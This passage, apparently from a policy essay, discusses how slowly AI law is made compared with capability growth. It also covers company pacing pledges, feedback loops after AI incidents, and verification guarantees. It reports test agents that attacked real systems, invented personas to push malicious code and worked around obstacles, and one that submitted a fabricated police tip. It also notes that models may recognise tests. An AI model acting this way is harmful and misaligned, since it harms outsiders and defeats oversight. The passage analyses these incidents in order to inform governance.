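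METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In its update of November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The EU's AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If a law proposed today took as long, the number of doublings in the meantime would be

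39 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 10.8,

and the tasks would become about 2^10.8, or roughly 1,800, times longer. An AI that could do an hour's work when somebody proposed the law could do a working year's when it took effect. The best public models already manage tasks of up to 27 hours, which would grow to about 27 working years. Nobody has a test for tasks that long, so the figure mostly shows how little today's legislators can know about the systems their law would have to cover.

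This calculation assumes that the current pace continues. In March 2025 METR put the doubling time over the previous six years at about seven months. At that rate, 39 months would allow only 5.6 doublings, or an increase of about 50 times. The calculation also understates the delay in legislating, because it starts with the proposal instead of the first good evidence of danger and stops when the Act became law. Counting until the AI Office could fine a developer gives 63 months, or 17.5 doublings at the current pace.

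METR's measure also depends heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most political decisions don't have such answers. Models did much worse when METR tested their judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 1,800-fold increase in task length therefore doesn't mean that AI has become 1,800 times better at running a ministry, and it is even weaker evidence of how many ministries would let AI do so.

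Laws also go out of date at different speeds. A test for whether a chatbot can help build a weapon may need revising every few months. A rule that welfare applicants can always see a caseworker with the power to decide their case would make as much sense after 11 doublings as before. Gradual disempowerment depends on which powers people keep, so legislators could write many of the relevant rules like the second one, without predicting what AI will be able to do. But such rules would get harder to defend as the software improved, because the caseworker would look more expensive by comparison.

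Some laws also take effect much faster than the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect about 12 months after it was introduced, long enough for 3.3 doublings. But it was a second attempt, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024. Counting from the introduction of that earlier bill, the process took 23 months, or 6.4 doublings.

### Agreeing in advance

Legislatures can shorten the lag by passing one law that lets an agency make later decisions. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply by default to any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can change that threshold, or apply the duties to a model below it, without a new law. Members of the Montreal Protocol used a similar arrangement to tighten their limits on CFCs.

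A rule can also take effect automatically when something measurable happens, as the EU's does when a new model crosses the threshold. Suppose it takes 6 months to notice a problem, 24 to agree on a response, 6 to design the law and 3 to enforce it, for the same total of 39 months. If an agency can agree in 3 months, the total falls to 18 months, or 5 doublings. If the rule already exists and a routine measurement triggers it within a month, only enforcement remains, and the total is about 4 months, or a little over one doubling. These figures are invented, but agreement took most of the time in several of the real crises too.

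An automatic rule needs an accurate measure. Officials can count the calculations used to train a model fairly easily, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer of them, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. Gradual disempowerment has no agreed measure. A legislature could still try an automatic rule, such as one that raises taxes on AI when labour's share of income falls below a set level, or one that stops an agency from automating further once too few of its staff can do the work without the software. Either rule could be set at the wrong level, but it would apply while people were still arguing about whether they had lost any power.

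Politicians can also undo what they agreed in advance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and Parliament adopted the change in June 2026. It took the EU about seven months to delay a central part of a law that had taken over three years to pass. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, so slow design work held up a law that had already been agreed. The extra 16 months allow time for another 4.4 doublings.

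### Why a company won't stop alone

Slow lawmaking would matter less if developers held back until the law caught up. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy that committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The directors in Critch's production web scenario give up their oversight for much the same reason, because each would stop if the others did.

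The pressure has grown since then. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

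The "RSI" in Mowshowitz's title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions people drew from the assessment. He thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all the research, because AI is already better at research than he had realised. He finds it weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since each improvement would have to produce enough extra research for the next. Even with unlimited ideas, researchers might run short of computing power to test them. A doubling in speed rules out the view that this shortage would prevent all acceleration, but the shortage could still matter later.

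Much of the evidence remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the information METR had found most useful. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This worry is reasonable, because publishing a faster method would spread it. But it means that competition makes it harder for the public to notice the danger, as well as harder for companies to stop.

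On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, but it continued to build them. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, it announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost it much.

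### Developers who ask for limits

Many people at AI companies want someone to slow all the companies down together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter was not binding, but it was evidence that people inside the companies were worried too.

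*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the phrase in September and gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

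Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The last step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He notes that companies would need the government's help to agree on a common pace, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Critch had named competition law as a possible obstacle five years earlier.

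*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader power to pace development. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei still opposes a pause, mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

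Anthropic would accept 60 to 90 days if its rivals had to do the same, which is between half and four-fifths of a doubling at METR's estimated pace. Its voluntary 14 days is about an eighth of a doubling, or between a sixth and a quarter of what it would accept under a shared rule. The company may be starting cautiously, but the gap is also a rough measure of competitive pressure, and it suggests that a binding rule could achieve a good deal more than voluntary action.

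David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company would shape the rules to suit itself. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic is ahead and a general slowdown might help it stay there. Audits and evaluators also cost a small company more, relative to its revenue, than a large one. But the speed limit would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, and Congress could exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act would tailor its requirements to a developer's size. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol partly out of self-interest, and the treaty still worked.

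Karpf (2026) raises a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially with guidance from the company that is winning. He thinks the proposals might be fine if somebody else wrote and enforced them. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer legislation to voluntary commitments.

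Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowing down, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. The disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take. An American law could slow development for long enough if alignment takes a year or two, but a ten-year slowdown would require a deal with China.

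These plans would do little directly about gradual disempowerment. They would slow the development of stronger AI, but firms and governments could keep handing decisions to the AI they already had. The delay would still help, because legislators and voters would have more time and the available AI would be less capable of replacing people. However, a society could also use the extra years to automate its institutions more thoroughly, including its welfare offices.

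### Promises with and without penalties

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term he has since ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

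These are sensible controls, and banks have similar ones. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. An internal team can also find a problem but lack the power to make its employer fix it. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

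These measures differ in what happens to those who ignore them. A developer that breaks the EU's rules or SB 53 could be fined, while a company that abandons the accord or Anthropic's 14-day wait faces embarrassment. Open letters are statements of intent that bind nobody. The bills in Congress are also statements of intent for now, though they could become the strongest measures of all.

The Federal Trade Commission may be able to hold AI companies to some of their promises. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised independent audits and never held them might be breaking the law. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency already has these powers, so it doesn't need to wait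 for Congress. However, enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises vaguely.

Courts could act without Congress too. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices. They are asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A court order would bind the companies immediately. But judges are usually reluctant to halt a whole industry over a harm that hasn't happened yet, and the companies would certainly appeal.

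### Washington and Beijing

Competition with China is the most common reason American officials give for avoiding strict rules, so an agreement between the two governments could do more than any national law. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side included this in a written statement.

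These talks have not set any limits on either country. A hotline can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it gave leaders a way to clear up a false alarm like the one in Critch's "flash war". They did not agree to limit long-range nuclear weapons until 1972. At METR's pace, nine years would bring 30 doublings, so the United States and China would have to get from talks to limits much faster.

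Such limits would also need a way to check compliance, since neither side would take the other's word. And a promise of human control could do very little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because people can meet it by approving whatever an AI recommends. An officer who approves every recommended target is taking part in the decision, and so is an official who approves every recommended benefit refusal. A useful agreement would have to specify how much time, information and authority these people must have.

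### When the government has the power

A government strong enough to slow down AI might use that power against its citizens. To enforce a pause or a slowdown, officials would need to know where the large data centres are and what they are computing, and be able to shut them down. If they also kept the most powerful models for themselves, they could automate much of the civil service and the police while everyone else had only weaker AI. The safety law would then have helped make the state less dependent on people, which is the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear most.

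Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025 because his successors had renewed it every year. The history of nuclear weapons is more mixed. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear materials and made much nuclear research secret. Presidents gained sole authority to order a nuclear strike and still have it. American democracy survived this concentration of power, but a president could use AI for tasks that nuclear weapons can't do, such as processing tax returns or policing a demonstration.

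Governments already buy AI. On the morning of the accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, and promised not to "stifle" the technology. Officials who depend on a company's models may hesitate to block its next model. Officials might also block a company for political reasons and call it a safety decision.

Power would still be concentrated without regulation, however. A few companies, whose directors the public can't vote out, would hold more of it, and a government could still take over those companies later. It is more useful to ask how much discretion a particular law gives officials. A fixed waiting period for every developer gives officials very little. A power to block individual models gives them more, and a licensing requirement for advanced AI lets them choose who may build it. A secret government project to build the strongest AI, with everyone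 else forbidden to compete, would be the most dangerous of these arrangements, even if its purpose was safety.

Congress could also limit how officials use their powers. It could make them publish their reasons, let the powers expire unless both houses renewed them, and forbid agencies to use any model banned as unsafe. The Senate draft already includes an appeal to the courts, an important protection, as people who lost their grants under South Africa's automated system found. But appeals are slow. If a case took a year and the company could release its model in the meantime, the court would be ruling on a system more than three doublings old. If the model stayed blocked during the appeal, a government with a grudge could hold back a harmless model for just as long.

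## Feedback loops and whether warnings lead to action

A court can rule on a harmful AI system only after someone notices the harm and brings a case, and regulators also need someone to tell them what went wrong. A working feedback loop has five steps, and people learn little if any one of them fails: an event occurs, someone detects it, someone reports it to people who can act, investigators find the cause, and practice changes.

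### How a loop breaks

The first step can fail in two ways. People can't learn from an event that kills them all, and some harms build up without any distinct event.

Even a dramatic event can go undetected for months. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside computer systems during a security test that should have been offline. Anthropic did not find out until August because its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had left out the relevant ones.

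Reports can also reach people who don't want to believe them. From 1999, local postmasters in Britain noticed that a new accounting program, Horizon, showed shortfalls they couldn't explain. Many rang the Post Office's helpline, where staff told them that nobody else was having trouble. The software was unreliable, but courts convicted more than 900 postmasters, mostly of theft or false accounting.

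NASA's history illustrates the last two steps. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers concluded that a wiring fault had probably started it and that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it much worse. They redesigned the spacecraft. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, NASA again had most of what it needed to know, but it didn't act on it. It knew that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA launched anyway, and seven people died.

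### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether seven AI models could find a protected piece of data on simulated computer networks. To find out how much the models could do, it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

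In the most serious incident, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. The human maintainer refused the code, despite pressure from several people the agent had invented. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

This began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it had stopped every run. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the test itself. AISI published its report on 4 August.

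AISI said the agents misbehaved because they were persistent, nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and an error in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In October AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not make attacks less common, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So the agents were probably not just mistaking reality for a game.

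AISI promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task had a legitimate solution. By 23 October, open internet access was no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The other incident was much less sophisticated. On 18 July, in one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not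 filling in forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. If the spam filter hadn't caught it, a detective might have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

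Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the tip along with other cases, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The company began changing its training and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

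| Step | UK security test | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 25–28 July | 18 July |
| Detection | 28 July | 28 September |
| Report | 4 August | Police 7 October, public 9 October |
| Cause | Partial explanation 4 August, further analysis in October | Partial explanation 9 October |
| Change | Runs stopped 28 July, open internet access no longer standard by 23 October | Live internet access off and training changes under way by 9 October |

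Detection took about three days in the first case and 72 in the second, which accounts for most of the difference between them. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from the beginning, but they could not have detected the problem on their own because nothing in the tip showed that a machine had written it. People who receive a letter, a refusal or a recommendation from an AI system will often be in the same position, and will depend on whoever runs the system to look for mistakes and admit them.

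Lessons also spread slowly between organisations. AISI announced on 4 August that evaluators should have to justify giving agents internet access. Anthropic, whose model had caused most of the trouble, turned off live internet access for its own evaluations 66 days later. In the meantime, on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a monitor that stops an agent from escaping a test or using an unexpected internet connection, ends the task and alerts a person. But the agent in the Philadelphia case was supposed to be online, so the monitor would probably not have stopped it.

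### Whether disasters would teach

People who expect society to respond in time usually expect small disasters to come before large ones. They think weaker AI systems will make mistakes while people can still correct them, and that each mistake will help engineers learn and persuade more voters that the danger is real. Mengesha notes that many researchers think harmful incidents or near misses will have to happen before strict and costly measures become politically possible.

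Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warning shots would work this way. In another supplement to their book, *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that an AI that could defeat humanity would not reveal itself through clumsy mistakes. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a much less capable AI, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that bad people were the real danger, and that the companies had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

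They also expect people to get used to warnings. By August 2025, AI systems had already lied to users and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and the world's response was "more or less, a collective shrug". Each incident could look like a slightly worse version of something people had already read about.

Yudkowsky and Soares's third argument is that when an AI misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what went wrong inside it. By contrast, they say, NASA could learn from Apollo 1 because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft.

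One of their own examples shows how a warning could lead to drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so. A modest AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials wanted one beforehand. This is close to what happened with Kefauver's drug bill, which was ready when the thalidomide scandal broke. The two sides therefore agree that preparation matters, and disagree mainly about whether a shock would lead to much action without it.

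It would support the optimists' view if an incident at one organisation led others to make changes, some of them binding or expensive. So would faster responses to later warnings than to earlier ones, and new models that behaved better in situations they hadn't been specifically trained for. The pessimists' view would be supported if attention faded as incidents got worse, if developers fixed only the most recent fault, or if governments responded to accidents by speeding up AI development.

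### What 2026 suggests

The events of 2026 are a partial test of whether warnings lead to action, because there were many incidents but no mass-casualty disaster. OpenAI disclosed a security incident on 21 July and Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July, five days before AISI's report. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says AISI saw the incidents together as a shift in the kind of risk AI poses. The Record describes policymakers as rattled, with questions about who was liable and what companies should have to disclose.

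Both AI companies and the government responded. When Amodei called in September for a slowdown, he gave an attack by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons. The leaders of six companies signed a safety accord with Trump that month, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents. They acted before anyone had died, as Barnett had predicted in 2023.

But the fast responses were ones that a single organisation could make alone. AISI, for example, needed nobody's permission to stop a test. Responses that required agreement were slower or weaker, such as an accord with no legal force. By early December, about four months after the first disclosures, Congress had still passed no law on the safety of advanced AI. It is too early to say that Congress has failed, though the US drug law of 1962 passed less than three months after the newspaper story about Kelsey.

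Anthropic also investigated the causes more thoroughly than Yudkowsky and Soares might have expected. In July it said that its models had attacked real systems because they appeared to think they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after re-running the models from different points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw and examining their internal activity. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were reckless about possible harm. It found no single root cause in their training. METR is to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

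Developers can reduce a fault even when they can describe it in detail but can't fully explain why it happens. In a simulated version of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. That is a real improvement, but 30 percent is still high. At that rate, a model that faced ten such situations would have about a 97 percent chance of taking at least one severely harmful action, if its behaviour in each was independent.

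The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. When AISI replayed its own scenario, newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become more careful, or better at recognising tests. Christiano worried that developers would find it hard to tell these two outcomes of training apart.

The record of 2026 is evidence against the prediction that people will ignore warnings, and weaker evidence that warnings lead to measures strong enough to matter. It also comes from the easiest kind of case, where somebody could identify an agent, a victim and a date.

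### Harm without an event

Suppose a city has 20 planning officers. In the first year it buys an AI system that drafts their reports, and the wait for a building permit falls from twelve weeks to six. Two years later, the city's planning committee begins to approve the system's recommendations without discussion unless someone objects. The city saves money by not replacing officers who retire. After ten years, a resident who asks why a tower is going up next door can get a polite, well-written answer, but can't find anyone at city hall who can change the decision.

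Each of these changes would pass a fair review. Permits come faster, costs fall, and complaints may well fall too. Nobody can detect anything going wrong, so the feedback loop doesn't start. A resident could complain about the overall result, but no authority is responsible for how much influence residents have. An investigator would find dozens of causes, most of them sensible decisions, and undoing them would make permits slower again. This failure differs from the one in Christiano's story, where the sensors stop reporting trouble, because here every report is accurate.

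Societies have noticed some gradual changes by measuring them regularly. Charles David Keeling began recording atmospheric carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, and his measurements showed a rise that no one could have felt from year to year. Such measurements can serve as a warning in place of a sudden event if people agree beforehand on which level should worry them.

Whether a measurement triggers a warning depends on what it is compared with. Suppose labour's share of income falls from 60 percent by one percentage point a year. An alarm set to go off when the share drops by more than three points in a year will never do so, even though the share will have halved after 30 years. An alarm set at a fixed level of 50 percent would go off after ten. People tend to compare with last year, so they can easily miss a gradual loss even with good data.

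### What anyone measures

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that could give early warning, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They include legislation on the theory that laws too complicated for people to understand are a sign that people no longer control the state.

No national statistical office appears to publish the first of these. One difficulty is defining it. A delivery firm with sales of $100 million a year might pay $1 million for an AI system that sets its prices, plans its routes and chooses its staff. The AI's share of the firm's sales is 1 percent if statisticians count what the firm pays for the AI, and 100 percent if they count the sales the AI directs. The second figure is the relevant one for disempowerment, but no firm has to report it.

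Existing statistics are closer to the first figure. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and Eurostat does so every year, but a firm that uses it to check spelling counts the same as one that uses it to run a warehouse. Under the UN's 2025 revision of the standards for calculating GDP, countries should list AI separately within their investment in software, though most will need several years to adopt the revision. The best available substitute is probably labour's share of income, which many countries already publish, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI and doesn't measure influence directly.

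Nobody seems to collect data on the share of major decisions that AI makes, either. Public registers, such as the Dutch one that lists Amsterdam's Smart Check, describe the systems that agencies use, but generally not how many decisions each system makes or how often staff overrule it. The share could also be misleading, because a company whose directors approved every AI recommendation in a ten-minute meeting could report that humans made all its major decisions. The rate at which staff overrule AI would be more informative, especially if inspectors also checked whether staff could still do the work without the software.

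Katz and colleagues (2020) studied the complexity of federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. They measured the statutes' length and the number of links between them, and found that both had grown substantially. This growth happened before lawmakers could have had much help from AI, so a further increase would not clearly be a result of AI use. Law also becomes more complicated when societies regulate more things, including AI.

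This is discouraging but not very expensive to fix. Statistical offices already survey thousands of firms, and a few extra questions about who makes decisions and who can reverse them would give a baseline while people still make most of them. A series that begins in 2035 might show little change, because much of the loss would have come before it started.

### Agreeing on responses beforehand

A measurement is of little use if nobody knows what to do when it reaches a worrying level. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies have this weakness because they concentrate on preventing failures and barely cover how companies, governments and others would work together after one. Prevention is worthwhile, but it won't always succeed. Even if it worked 99 times out of 100, the chance of at least one failure across a hundred independent dangers would be about 63 percent.

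The gap exists mostly for financial reasons. Everyone benefits when society can absorb a shock, but the cost falls on whoever slows down or pays for staff and equipment that may never be needed, so each company would like the others to pay. Companies also prefer vague plans, because a precise promise limits what they can do later and regulators can hold them to it. And if no company knows what the others would do in a crisis, each has less reason to take an expensive precaution that might achieve nothing unless others act too.

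Some companies have published conditional plans, but these can allow weaker safeguards rather than require stronger ones. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same level of capability without similar safeguards. Other companies can at least see how Anthropic might respond to competitive pressure, even though that response could be to weaken its safety measures.

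Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what money and staff it had set aside. It would also explain the organisation's reasoning, so that others could predict its response to situations nobody had listed. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or computing power, and those that failed to act as promised could lose a deposit.

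Such a plan could have sped up the response to the July incidents. Suppose Anthropic had filed a commitment to suspend live internet access in its evaluations within a week of disclosing that one of its models had attacked outsiders during a test. After its disclosure of 30 July, it would have suspended access by 6 August instead of in October. The commitment would not have prevented the false tip of 18 July, but it might have led Anthropic to search its logs sooner.

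Mengesha acknowledges that a registry could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, industry might influence the choice, and organisations might file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out. Britain's assurances before COVID-19 that it was well prepared illustrate the last risk. Regular exercises would expose some of the empty plans, and deposits would make filing them costly. Mengesha also thinks a worldwide registry is unrealistic for now, and would start with one country or two allies. Starting soon with an imperfect system would be better than waiting for a perfect one, because institutions need practice.

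The registry would be easiest to use for sudden emergencies, but Mengesha wants its triggers to include harm to society as well as technical tests of AI models. A scenario could therefore describe a ministry whose staff had overruled none of the software's last 10,000 decisions, or a country where labour's share of income had fallen below half. Officials would have to say in advance whether they would hire people, restrict the software or do nothing. Most would find the question awkward, but it would be easier to answer honestly while the ministry still had staff who could do the work.

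## Security guarantees and what they can cover

A feedback loop can help only after something has gone wrong, and people may not get a second try if a mistake makes them lose control. A security guarantee would give them good reason to trust a system or a rival beforehand. Four kinds come up in discussions of AI.

| Guarantee | What it assures | To whom | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A system always meets a written specification | Anyone who can run the checker | The specification matches what people want, and the model of the world is accurate |
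| Safety case | The risk of using a system in a given setting is acceptable | Whoever may see the evidence | The evidence is sound, and somebody has thought of the main dangers |
| Protection against theft | Nobody can copy a model or tamper with the computers that run it | The developer and its government | Staff, suppliers and encryption are trustworthy |
| Treaty verification | A rival is keeping to agreed limits | The other parties | The rival has no large hidden sites, and the limits address the real danger |

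### Proof, and what it is a proof of

Testing can find faults in an AI system but can't show that there are none left. OpenAI's testers spent months on ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed holding powerful AI to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Its approach doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI itself works, and has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification in the world the model describes, or at least an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

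Suppose a hospital machine gives patients a strong painkiller, and an AI chooses the time and size of each dose. The specification allows each patient 40 milligrams a day, and the verifier proves that the machine will never exceed this. One night it gives a patient 40 milligrams at ten to midnight and another 40 at ten past. The proof was correct, but the specification counted calendar days. The engineers change the limit to cover any 24-hour period. Then a patient who is already wearing a painkiller patch from another ward stops breathing after a dose from the machine. This time the world model was wrong, because it assumed that patients got the drug only from the machine. A machine that never dispensed anything would satisfy either specification, so the engineers also have to require that it relieve pain, which is much harder to define.

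Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If a hospital's AI model is guaranteed to get at most one dose in 10,000 wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance that every dose is correct is at least about 90 percent over 1,000 doses, but the guaranteed minimum falls to about 37 percent over 10,000.

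A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The first reply is good, but the second is weaker because if only an AI could understand the model, people would again have to trust an AI.

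Checking the proofs is no longer the main obstacle. In 2009, researchers finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification. seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines. The program that checks a proof can stay small however long the proof gets. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines are enough, so people need to understand only those lines and not the proof. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green observed that some of the most exciting recent results in mathematics came with proofs that a computer could check.

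Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement somebody wrote down. Mathematicians could agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states without being able to prove it, but nobody has an agreed statement of "this AI will not harm people". The cryptographer Matthew Green similarly argues in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a computer can check a proof that a code-breaking attack works, but human experts often still have to check the wording of the theorem.

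The largest attempt to put the 2024 proposal into practice has become less ambitious about AI itself. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. He hoped to show that AI could help run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and thereby persuade people that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for this work because ordinary models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

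*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 for the ARIA programme she now runs, moves £18 million in savings into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also thinks that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's page on the programme adds that fast progress disproved one of the original hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA has dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including one on containing AI agents.

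This change is sensible because engineers can often state exactly what a piece of software must never do. In an earlier American project, verified software on a crewed helicopter withstood sustained attacks by testers. But a guarantee about the software around an AI covers much less than a guarantee about the AI's effects on the world.

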